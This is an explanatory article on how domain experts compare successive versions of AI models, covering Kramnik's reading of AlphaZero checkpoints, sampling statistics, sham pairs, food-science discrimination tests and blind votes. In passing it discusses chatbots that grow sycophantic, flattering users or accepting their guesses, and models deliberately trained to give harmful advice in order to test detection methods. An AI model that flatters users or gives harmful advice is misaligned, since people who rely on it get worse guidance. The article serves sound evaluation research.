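# Expert qualitative comparison of model checkpoints as an evaluation method

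## What experts are asked to do when they compare two versions of a model

Expert qualitative comparison of model checkpoints, or expert comparison for short, is a way of evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A person who knows the relevant field reads what two versions of the model produced and describes in words how they differ, for example "the newer version flatters more". Most evaluations produce a score instead. In the clearest published trial, the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik compared successive versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Most of the later evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers replace these models so often that users regularly ask what changed. How much to trust an expert's answer depends on what the expert is trying to do.

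### Where the versions come from

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. From time to time, the developer saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint restores the model as it was when the copy was saved, so anyone with two checkpoints can put the same question to both.

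Few developers publish the whole sequence. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), releasing 380 checkpoints from six models. The team trained its largest model in three stages, starting each later stage from the checkpoint the previous one produced. Pre-training, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material, gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the computing power. Mid-training continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including much longer documents. In post-training, which took 13.3 days, the team trained five specialised copies of the model for work such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and trained the result on demonstrations of good performance.

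Post-training matters most for expert comparison because it strongly influences how a chatbot treats its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Changing the weight on one signal can change how the model treats users without changing its factual knowledge.

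Versions multiply partly because a company can repeat post-training without starting from scratch. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had often tested separately. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Even neighbouring checkpoints from a single run can differ. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the developers ran a quick 19-item test on checkpoints from two runs. Scores were 14 or higher and varied between nearby checkpoints. The team shipped the checkpoints from steps 690 and 590, which had each reached the top score in their run.

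A model update puts a new version into service, but it need not involve a new checkpoint. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) separate changes to a model's parameters from changes to the system around it, such as its standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters on its output, the tools it can use, or the rules that route questions to different models. For example, on 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. That same month it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. In doing so it accidentally cut one setting, which it restored on 4 February. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts both saved models and models combined with revised instructions, tools or settings as candidate versions.

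All of these can look alike from outside. An expert who reads only a model's answers may correctly notice that it has become terser but wrongly attribute the change to retraining. The product's name is little help, because it can stay the same when the model changes. Abraham and Bucknall note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. There are also many versions to compare. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 versions from only six model families, all released between March 2025 and October 2026, and includes only versions that one reseller still offered.

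### Detecting, preferring and describing

People who say they have "compared" two versions of a model may have detected a difference, chosen the version they preferred, or described how the versions differ. Expert comparison is meant to produce a description, but reports of it often give evidence only of detection or preference.

An invented example shows how an expert can do well at one of the three tasks and badly at another. A developer retrains a medical chatbot, and the new version too readily accepts whatever diagnosis the user suggests. Three clinicians each read the same twenty pairs of answers, one from each version. The nurse picks out the newer version's answer in 18 pairs but describes that version only as "friendlier", which misses the important change. The pharmacist prefers the newer answer in 16 pairs and can't say why, so the preference is consistent but favours the version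 that gives worse medical advice. The family doctor writes, correctly, that the new version agrees too easily with the user's own guess, but picks out the newer answer in only 11 pairs, about what guessing would produce. The doctor's description came from the developer's announcement rather than from the answers.

Food scientists have long separated these tasks, because a manufacturer who changes a recipe needs to know whether customers will notice, what they will notice and whether they will mind. Stone (2018), in *Example food*, assigns each question its own kind of test and panel: 20 to 30 people to determine whether two products differ, about 12 to describe the difference, and 75 to 100 to find out which product people prefer. The people who describe the difference need the most training, which *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products* puts at 10 to 120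 hours, including time spent agreeing on a shared vocabulary.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people can sense a change but misidentify it. In *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, Howe and Webb (2014) showed ten people pairs of photographs of the same woman, one after the other. In 100 trials, one of nine things had changed, such as her glasses or her lipstick; in 40 others, none of the nine had. On average, the observers reported a change in 73 of the 100 trials, identifying it correctly in 60 and incorrectly in the other 13.

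Some of those 13 must be lucky guesses, and the 40 unchanged pairs allow an estimate of how many. Let P be the share of unchanged pairs in which an observer reports a change. An observer who misses a real change will presumably also say "yes" with probability P and "no" with probability 1 − P. So for every real change to which the observer said "no", there should be P/(1 − P) missed changes to which the observer said "yes" by guessing. A blind guess among nine options is wrong eight times in nine. If the observer said "yes" to Y of the 100 real changes, the expected number of wrong names from guessing is therefore 8/9 × P/(1 − P) × (100 − Y). This averaged 8.7, which leaves about four trials in a hundred in which observers sensed a change without identifying it. The effect is small, and the test used photographs rather than prose. But guessing produced twice as many of the apparent cases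 as perception did, which is a good reason to include unchanged pairs in comparisons of AI models too.

An expert may also describe only part of what changed. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* reports that when an item on a screen changes in brightness, or in both brightness and colour, observers readily see the brightness change but do not know whether the colour changed too. A reader of chatbot answers could easily notice an obvious change in length but not know whether a subtler change in accuracy came with it.

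### What benchmarks and votes leave out

The usual way to compare two versions is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their scores don't depend on anyone's mood. But *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can detect only what their designers meant them to measure, so an unexpected shift in behaviour between two releases goes unrecorded.

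A single total also hides much of what a benchmark measures. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two small open models, Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%, but the newer model was reliably better on 321 questions and reliably worse on 270. Chance accounts for a good part of this, since randomly swapping the version labels could produce up to about 229 changes in either direction. The pattern by subject was not random, however. The newer model improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. Scoring each question separately reveals these changes, but no way of scoring exam questions will reveal that a model has become ingratiating. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow, it acknowledged that such problems "don't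 always show up in benchmarks".

Votes can reflect some qualities that benchmarks miss. On a public "arena", a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one before the site names the models. The voter can respond to anything in the answers, including things no test designer anticipated, but the vote doesn't record the reason for the choice. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from the French government's arena and found that answers with more bold type tended to win, even after they controlled for length, vocabulary and model. When they adjusted the ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. The adjusted ranking did not agree any better with other measures of ability, so the voters weren't necessarily fooled; clear layout may be part of what makes an answer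 good. The votes alone can't settle this, but a written comment such as "same content, easier to scan" would settle it for the pair being compared.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could also declare both answers bad. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of such verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. People's standards had risen, but their judgement of which answer was better had held steady. An expert who says from memory that a model "has got worse since last year" is therefore much less reliable than one who can compare both sets of answers directly.

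### Who counts as a domain expert

"Domain expert" covers two kinds of people. One is skilled at the task the model performs, such as a grandmaster for a chess program or a physician for a medical chatbot, and can recognise a deep move or a dangerous dosage. The other knows how the model is supposed to behave. OpenAI's in-house testers, whose sessions the company calls "vibe checks", are experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, the document that sets out intended behaviour, almost by heart. They may not be able to judge a dosage, but they should quickly notice if a model has started to flatter users. They usually ask whether the new model behaves as it should, which is a slightly different question from how it compares with the previous one.

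An evaluation can be called "expert evaluation" without anyone describing how the models differ. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it reported that expert reviewers preferred it to the earlier o3 in every category tested and rated it higher for clarity, comprehensiveness, instruction-following and accuracy. These results are useful to a buyer, but a reader doesn't learn from them what o3-pro did differently.

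Skill at a task does not show that someone can tell two versions of a model apart. Candidates for Stone's food panels go through about 30 to 40 trials, and only those who beat chance take part. According to Stone, about 30% of any population fails, regardless of age or how often they consume the product. There is no reason to expect the same figure for physicians reading chatbot answers, but a developer could easily take the same precaution by testing candidates on a few dozen pairs for which the correct judgment is known before relying on their judgments of other pairs.

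### What a reliable method would have to show

An expert comparing two versions of a model may report that the newer one does something more often when nothing has changed. Researchers can measure how often this happens by including sham pairs, which are two sets of outputs from the same version presented as if they came from different versions. The expert may also miss a real change. Misses are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of what changed in an ordinary release. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their work on automated comparison, where they can grade the differences a method finds but cannot tell how many it missed. Researchers can test for misses of a particular behaviour by using a planted change, meaning they train that behaviour into a model on purpose and check whether the expert reports it.

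The description must also be correct. It helps to measure this with two numbers, as Kempf and colleagues do, using new pairs of answers that played no part in forming the description. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the described behaviour appears. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the behaviour belongs to the version the description names. When Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained on risky financial advice, the description "gives harmful advice" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. An expert who read twenty such pairs would have about an even chance of seeing no examples. The description also needs a useful level of generality. "Uses the '|' character more" is too narrow to help anyone, and "gives better responses" is too vague to check.

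Experts working separately should also arrive at similar descriptions. Wide disagreement would cast serious doubt on their descriptions, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues who had the same training or read the same announcement can make the same mistake.

The last requirement is evidence beyond the expert's impression. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs and actions, and a simple count is often enough. When automated tools suggested that a preview release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, Kempf and colleagues counted them and found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. Internal, or mechanistic, evidence comes from the model's parameters and from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Some changes may be visible only in internal evidence. The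 same researchers examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption barely appeared in its answers to ordinary questions, and neither of their methods, which use only outputs, found it. A human expert reading the same answers would have had almost no evidence of it either. The researchers thought that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but outsiders don't have that access to closed commercial models.

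## What a chess champion saw in successive versions of AlphaZero

Chess suits expert comparison unusually well because two versions of a program can play each other, every game has a result, and strong players share a vocabulary for explaining why one side won. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied what a self-taught chess program learns and when, mostly by examining its internals with statistical tools. For one short part, they asked Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, to study games between successive checkpoints and explain what had changed.

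### The games Kramnik studied

AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with a prediction of the game's result. The search uses the network repeatedly to explore likely continuations before the program chooses a move. The network starts with random parameters and is trained on games the program plays against itself, without using any human games. Training adjusts the network to better predict both the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. The researchers wanted a champion because an ordinary player can't say much about moves at that level.

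McGrath and colleagues trained their network for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions. They took four checkpoints from a single training run for Kramnik to assess, at 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k steps. Even the last had completed less than 13% of the full run, so the assessment covers only early development, when differences were large. We therefore don't know whether Kramnik could have described the difference between, say, the versions at 800k and 900k steps.

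The researchers generated 100 games for each of three pairings of neighbouring versions: 16k against 32k, 32k against 64k, and 64k against 128k. Kramnik analysed the games before seeing the study's other results. The article's main text does not state how many of the 300 games he studied closely, or how much search the versions used for each move. The amount of search matters for diagnosing mistakes, since a version might lose a piece because its network misjudged the position or because its search stopped too soon.

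Games between two versions of AlphaZero differ from the material used in most chatbot comparisons, where two chatbots answer the same question separately and a reader compares the answers. In a game, the versions respond to each other, so a weakness in one tends to show up when the other exploits it. This helps the expert a great deal, but it also means that how a version looks depends partly on its opponent.

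### What the scores show by themselves

The 32k version won all 100 of its games against the 16k version. The 64k version then won 79 games against the 32k version, drew 20 and lost one. For the last pairing, the article gives the 128k version 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.

Chess players usually express such results as a gap in Elo rating, a scale on which every 400 points multiplies one side's odds of scoring by ten. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the 64k version scored 79 + 10 = 89 points out of 100. If *s* is the share of the points, the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), and the gap is

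gap = 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

For *s* = 0.89, the odds are about 8.1 to 1 and the gap is 363 points. The formula gives no finite gap for a score of 100%, but it does give a rough lower limit. A version that won 97% of its games, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 points, would win 100 in a row only about one time in twenty, so the gap between 16k and 32k was very probably above 600 points.

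The missing 20 games leave the third gap uncertain. The simplest explanation is an error in one of the three numbers. The gap is 263 points if there should be 72 wins, 164 if there should be 40 draws, and 85 if there should be 28 losses. The figure of 20 draws may have been repeated from the previous pairing, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. The newer version was clearly stronger whichever number is wrong.

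The scores show that each version improved on the last, by a smaller margin each time. The researchers needed Kramnik to describe how each version improved, which the scores don't measure.

### Kramnik's three descriptions

Kramnik found the first pairing the simplest to explain. In his assessment, the 16k version had only a crude understanding of material, the total value of the pieces each side has left. Beginners learn early that a queen is worth far more than a knight, but it is harder to work out who will be ahead after a long series of captures. The 16k version misjudged this in complicated positions and entered exchanges it should have avoided. The 32k version had a solid grasp of material and won by exploiting these mistakes.

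Kramnik thought the main difference in the second pairing was how well each version understood king safety in imbalanced positions, where the two sides have different advantages, such as extra pieces for one and an attack for the other. The 32k version could underestimate its opponent's attacks and the value of a sacrifice, in which a player gives up material for an advantage that may take many moves to appear. It also overestimated its own attacks, which left it in losing positions. Kramnik added that the 64k version seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

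King safety came up again in the third pairing, where he thought the 128k version had a much deeper understanding of which attacks would succeed. Sometimes the 64k version sacrificed material, and the 128k version took it, defended well, and eventually won with the extra material. He saw less of a difference in positional play (slow advantages such as well-placed pieces and sound pawns) or in the endgame, when few pieces remain.

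These descriptions are useful because each covers a behaviour and how it leads to losses, at a level of generality that another grandmaster could check. The 64k version beat the 32k version by 79 to 1, but the score alone doesn't show that the loser misjudged attacks on the king. The remark that one version is "somewhat stronger in all aspects" is far less useful, because it would fit almost any match with a clear winner.

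The descriptions also show how much the opponent matters. The 64k version's sacrifices look like deep strategy when the weaker 32k version can't follow them, and like unsound attacks when the stronger 128k version can refute them. The 64k version's parameters were the same in both pairings. If Kramnik had seen only one pairing, he might have called the 64k version a gifted attacker or a reckless one, depending on which he saw. He was describing how two versions compared, and his descriptions don't easily translate into statements about either version alone.

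A more serious doubt is that the explanations may not rule out much. Decisive chess games nearly always end because one player has lost too much material or can't protect the king, so "misjudges material" and "misjudges attacks" would sound reasonable for the losing side in almost any one-sided match. The informative part is the pattern across pairings: material explains the first match but not the later ones, and positional play changed less than attacking judgement in the third. A second grandmaster could test that pattern by reading the games without labels and trying to match each description to its pairing. With only three pairings, though, a pure guess would get all three right one time in six, so a convincing test would need games from many more checkpoints.

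McGrath and colleagues concluded that the descriptions agreed with their other findings, including a regression that related the network's evaluation of a position to concepts such as material and king safety. They summarised the sequence as piece values first, then mobility, attack and defence, and finally more sophisticated trade-offs. But the article summarises Kramnik's assessments in the third person instead of reproducing his notes, so readers can't tell which observations he made first, which he was most confident in, or whether the summaries omit any.

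None of Kramnik's three summaries mentions openings, although the network's opening preferences changed between the versions he compared. The researchers tracked the probabilities the network assigned to opening moves and found a rapid shift between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. When White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 legal replies. At the start of training, the network gave four replies that people consider standard a combined probability of about 20%, the same as choosing at random. By about 60,000 steps, it gave them 80%. Kramnik also contributed to the study's separate analysis of openings, so he may have seen no reason to repeat it. Still, the omission shows that a list of what an expert noticed is a poor guide to everything that changed, even when the expert is a world champion.

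### How more games could test a description

Kramnik thought the 64k and 128k versions differed more in judging attacks than in positional play, a claim specific enough to test with more games. Tactics are short, forcing sequences of moves, such as a series of captures or a direct attack on the king. Researchers could have the two versions play 1,000 games from ten openings that usually lead to tactical play and another 1,000 from ten that usually lead to positional play. If Kramnik is right, the newer version should win by more in the tactical games. The table shows invented results for such a test.

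| Openings (invented results) | Newer version's wins, draws and losses | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | 500, 400 and 100 | 70% | 147 points |
| Positional | 440, 440 and 120 | 66% | 115 points |

In this example, the newer version does better in the tactical openings, as one would expect from Kramnik's description. But the difference is only four percentage points, so it is worth checking how easily luck could have produced it.

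The standard error measures how far a score would typically stray from its true value if the same match were played again, and it depends on how much individual results vary. From the records in the table, the standard deviation of a single result is about a third of a point in each set. Dividing that by the square root of 1,000, the number of games, gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for each average. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is larger by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference of four percentage points is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than one time in a hundred.

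This calculation treats the 1,000 games in a set as independent, and they may not be. One opening might suit the newer version, and some games might follow nearly the same course. If the researchers divided the games evenly, each opening would supply 100 of them, and a correlation ρ between results from the same opening would multiply the variance by 1 + 99ρ. A correlation of 0.01 would almost double the variance and reduce the result from 2.7 standard errors to 1.9. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce it to about 1.1. This would matter little to someone interested only in those twenty openings. But Kramnik's description concerned positional play in general, and ten openings of each kind is a small sample for that purpose, however many games the versions play from them.

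Even a perfectly measured difference between versions wouldn't show which skill the program learned first. If we could mark each skill out of 100, the three later versions might score 70, 80 and 85 for positional play and 30, 50 and 65 for tactics. Tactical skill would improve more at both steps, by 20 and 15 marks against 10 and 5, even though positional skill had developed earlier and so had less room left to grow. A large gain between two checkpoints shows that the program was learning during that interval, but not how much it already knew at the start.

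The openings themselves may also affect the size of the rating gap. In tactical positions, a single mistake can often lose the game at once, while quiet positions give the weaker side more chances to recover and draw. Draws pull the score towards 50% and shrink the gap, so the same improvement in general ability could produce a larger gap in tactical openings. The two sets also would not separate the skills cleanly, since a game that begins quietly can be decided by a tactical mistake thirty moves later.

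Among the earliest checkpoints, one version can win every game, as 32k did against 16k, and the scores then can't show where its advantage is greatest.

### What the design leaves open

Kramnik was the only expert, so there is no way to separate what the games show from what he tends to notice. Another grandmaster might have described the same games in similar terms, or might have thought that the 32k version's main problem was passive pieces and that its king's defences collapsed as a result. A 100-game match between two copies of the same version would also have produced losses, each with an explanation. The researchers didn't give Kramnik such a match as a control, so nobody knows what he would have written about it.

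Kramnik was not independent of the project either. He is one of the article's nine authors, and *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, published on Chess.com, describes the study as his second collaboration with DeepMind. In the first, he and the company's researchers used AlphaZero to explore chess under altered rules. That experience probably made him a better reader of its games, but it also gave him time to form a view of how the program plays. Because he wasn't shown the other results, he couldn't simply match his descriptions to them. He could still have shared his co-authors' expectations about which ideas would matter, since material and king safety are standard ideas in chess.

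Human beginners learn what the pieces are worth before they learn to judge a speculative attack, and Kramnik's account of AlphaZero follows the same order. This may be because the program learned in that order, or because a chess teacher would expect that order and look for it. The main text mentions hiding the other results from him, but not the version labels.

Hiding the labels might not have achieved much, because the results would usually reveal which version was newer. In the first pairing, the result of any single game identifies the newer version. In the second, the winner of a decisive game is the newer version 79 times out of 80. In the third, if the printed wins and losses are correct, the newer version won 52 of 60 decisive games, so a reader who saw five of them and picked the version with more wins would be right about 98% of the time. Readers who know which version is stronger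 can interpret an ambiguous sacrifice as deep or unsound depending on which version made it. To conceal which was stronger, the researchers would have had to remove the results and the endings of the games, or show the moves that each version chose in the same set of positions.

All four checkpoints came from one training run, and other runs can turn out differently. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and examined its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good, one of them the Berlin defence, which Kramnik made fashionable at the highest level. After a million steps, two of the trained networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred the alternative just as strongly. A preference between two equally good moves is a matter of style,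 and the order in which a program learns about material and attack may well vary less between runs. Kramnik's reading can't confirm that, because he saw the early development of only one network.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that people who look for patterns in the program's games still interpret its play through human knowledge, which limits what they can discover. Kramnik's three descriptions contain only ideas that chess players already had. Those ideas may have been enough for the first 128,000 steps, because the program was still making mistakes that a strong player would recognise. If a later version had improved in a way that chess players had no name for, a grandmaster might have noticed only that it won more often.

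## What experts are shown, and whether they can tell two versions apart

Kramnik had 100 games per pairing to study, and in every game the two versions of AlphaZero played each other. Language models rarely compete so directly, which means the organisers of an expert comparison must decide what the models will write and how much of it the expert will read. These decisions limit what the expert can notice. The versions of AlphaZero also differed so much in strength that nobody needed to ask whether Kramnik could tell them apart, but he might not have been able to distinguish two versions of a chatbot.

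### Choosing the material

Giving both versions the same prompts ensures that differences between the answers don't come from the questions, but the choice of prompts still affects which differences appear. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Their methods missed a planted change that made a model assume its user was a woman, partly because few of the prompts were likely to expose this assumption. They suggest choosing prompts more likely to bring out a behaviour of interest, but this helps only if someone already suspects the behaviour.

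Experts can also write their own prompts. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, tried this after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts on personal subjects, such as dating advice, and saw an answer from each model, labeled A and B. Over 850 conversations, they rated the models on 13 qualities and explained their ratings in writing. Writing their own prompts lets experts pursue a suspicion, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow. But each expert sees different material, so when two disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is their judgment or the material.

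Hand-picked answers are riskier than hand-picked prompts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), human raters tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers. To find out why, they randomly selected 60 turns from those on which the two models' scores differed and asked evaluators to describe what they saw. GPT-4o seemed wordier and less engaging. Sampling this way is an efficient way to explain a gap in scores, but it can't show how often GPT-4o is wordier in general, because it leaves out every turn on which the models scored the same. The problem is worse when a developer shows an expert only the most striking pairs.

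Longer answers contain more evidence of which model wrote them, up to a point. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text. Accuracy rose as the classifiers were given more text and began to level off at about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An expert with a few hours would therefore probably learn more from fifty answers of that length than from ten very long ones. The exception is behaviour that takes time to appear, such as giving in after a user has objected three times.

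Organisers sometimes remove differences between models on purpose. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a public voting site whose anonymous creator told both models to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This makes the vote on content fairer, but it would be a mistake in an expert comparison, because length and formatting may be what changed.

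The expert also needs several answers to each prompt from each version. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one version gives different answers to the same question. With only one answer from each version, the expert can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Sun and colleagues scored how many words pairs of answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same model averaged 0.66, and pairs from different models averaged 0.50.

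*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) shows how misleading a single answer could be. The researchers had five chatbots score presidential actions twice a day. In September 2026, Mistral moved their account to a new version of its chatbot, and the chatbot's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.50. But before the move, two runs on the same day had differed by an average of 0.66, so someone who asked once before the change and once after it would have seen a drop hardly larger than the usual same-day difference. The researchers could be confident that the chatbot had changed because they had many runs to average. Its written comments also roughly tripled in length, which even a casual user might have noticed.

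### How many answers it takes to see something rare

Suppose a version shows some behaviour in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that a single answer lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers with the behaviour | 20 answers | 100 answers | 500 answers | 3,000 answers |
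|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 39% | 95% |

The top row uses the rate at which the change planted by Kempf and colleagues produced harmful advice. An expert who read 100 answers from that model would almost certainly see an example. If the rate were one in a thousand, the expert would probably see none, although a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day would give harmful advice 10,000 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour that occurs at rate *p*, an expert has to read about 3/*p* answers. At one in a thousand, that is 3,000 answers, or fifty hours of reading at a minute each.

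Well-chosen prompts can considerably reduce the number of answers an expert needs to read. If a model gives harmful advice in 34% of its answers about investments and in no others, and a tenth of ordinary prompts concern investments, its overall rate is 3.4%. An expert would then need to read 87 answers to ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing harmful advice, but only ten answers about investments for a 98% chance.

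Seeing the behaviour once in the newer version doesn't show that anything has changed, because the older version may do it too. Say the older version does it in 1% of answers and the newer one in 3.4%, and an expert reads 100 answers from each. About 17% of the time, the newer version's sample will contain no more examples than the older version's. Even a difference in the right direction may be due to chance. If the expert finds three examples from the newer version and one from the older, two identical versions that produced four examples between them would show a split at least that strong in the same direction five times in sixteen. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 1% and 3.4%, the expert would need about 580 answers from each version. Nobody can keep track of such rates by impression, so the expert should count the examples.

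### Tests borrowed from food science

Food scientists use discrimination tests to find out whether people can tell two similar products apart. In the triangle test, a taster receives three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* lists the six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB), which the organisers use at random so that tasters can't identify the odd sample from its position. Tasters have to choose even if they notice no difference, in which case they will be right one time in three on average.

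In 30 trials, guessing therefore produces ten correct answers on average. It produces 14 or more about 9.0% of the time and 15 or more about 4.3% of the time, so 15 is the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level. Although half the answers are correct at that score, it suggests that tasters noticed the difference in only about a quarter of the trials. If they notice it in a share *d* of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right in *d* + (1 − *d*)/3 of them, which equals one half when *d* = 1/4.

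A score that guessing could easily produce doesn't show that the products are the same. In *The sensory evaluation and antimicrobial efficacy of Lactobacillus acidophilus supernatant*, 11 of 30 people picked out the milk with an added preservative, and the researchers concluded that the additive would not affect the milk's sensory qualities. But if people noticed a difference in a quarter of trials, a test with 30 trials would miss it 43% of the time. A large test, however, can detect differences too small to matter. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people tried to tell two wines apart in 390 triangle tests and were right 42% of the time. That is far too often to be luck, but it suggests that they noticed the difference in only about 13% of trials.

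The triangle test doesn't transfer easily to language models, because two answers from the same version can differ far more than two glasses of milk from the same carton. They may recommend completely different recipes, for example. A reader given three answers might then pick out the one with the unusual recipe, even if a different answer came from the other version. Three sets of perhaps ten answers each would work better. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that the samples should differ only in the change under study. For models, this means using the same system prompt, tools and settings for both versions, unless those are what the developer changed.

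An ABX test avoids some of these problems. The reader studies labelled examples from versions A and B, then decides which version produced an unlabelled sample, X. Guessing is right half the time, so significance at the 5% level takes 20 correct answers out of 30. The reader can study as many examples as necessary before starting, which helps when the versions differ only in how often they do something. But the reader knows from the labels that A and B are different, so the test can't measure how often readers would report a change that wasn't there.

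### What sham pairs measure

In real comparisons, experts usually have to decide whether anything changed at all, which is also the task in a same–different test. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain that the answers are hard to interpret because the threshold for calling two samples different varies between people and over time. A reader who answers "different" every time will be right about every pair that really differs, even if they can't tell any of the versions apart.

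Experts may report a change between two sets of answers even when both come from the same checkpoint. Showing them such sets, called sham pairs, measures how often this happens, as long as both sets were generated with the same prompts and settings. The false-report rate is the share of sham pairs in which the expert reports a change.

An expert might judge 20 real pairs and 20 sham pairs in random order and report a change in 14 of the real pairs and 6 of the sham pairs, a false-report rate of 30%. If she also says "changed" 30% of the time when she misses a real change, the share *d* of real changes that she notices satisfies *d* + 0.3(1 − *d*) = 0.7, so *d* is about 57%. Twenty sham pairs give only a rough estimate of the false-report rate. Even if she had made no false reports, her true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

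When most updates change very little, a false-report rate of 30% can mean that most reported changes are false. Suppose that 10 of a developer's next 100 updates noticeably alter the model's behaviour. On average, this expert would report a change in 7 of those 10 and in 27 of the other 90, so only about one in five of her reports would be right.

Sun and colleagues ran something close to a sham test on classifiers. They had one model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer prompts using four methods of choosing the next token, then trained classifiers to tell the methods apart in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 50.0%, which is chance, to 59.6%. It was highest when the model always chose the most likely token in one set of answers and sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities in the other. Since even classifiers trained on thousands of examples could barely tell these answers apart, an expert who confidently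 describes a difference in a true sham pair is almost certainly reading meaning into chance. The sampling method did have a small effect, which is a reason to keep it the same throughout a comparison.

### What blind votes can and can't show

Blind votes are often the evidence that attracts the most attention when a new chatbot comes out. Voters only choose the answer they prefer, so an even split could mean that they can't tell the models apart, or that they easily can and half prefer each one.

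In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts and asked his followers to vote. The newer model won only one of the five, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), although Karpathy preferred it every time and thought he was noticing subtleties the voters had missed. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives the newer model's share on the first three prompts as 56%, 43% and 35%. In a large poll, 35% is too far from half to be luck, so the voters were responding to some difference between the answers. With only five pairs of answers, though, that difference may have been specific to those jokes.

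In three comparisons reported in *Introducing GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's own testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o for 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries. Karpathy's poll used a different older model, different prompts and different judges, so these results don't contradict it.

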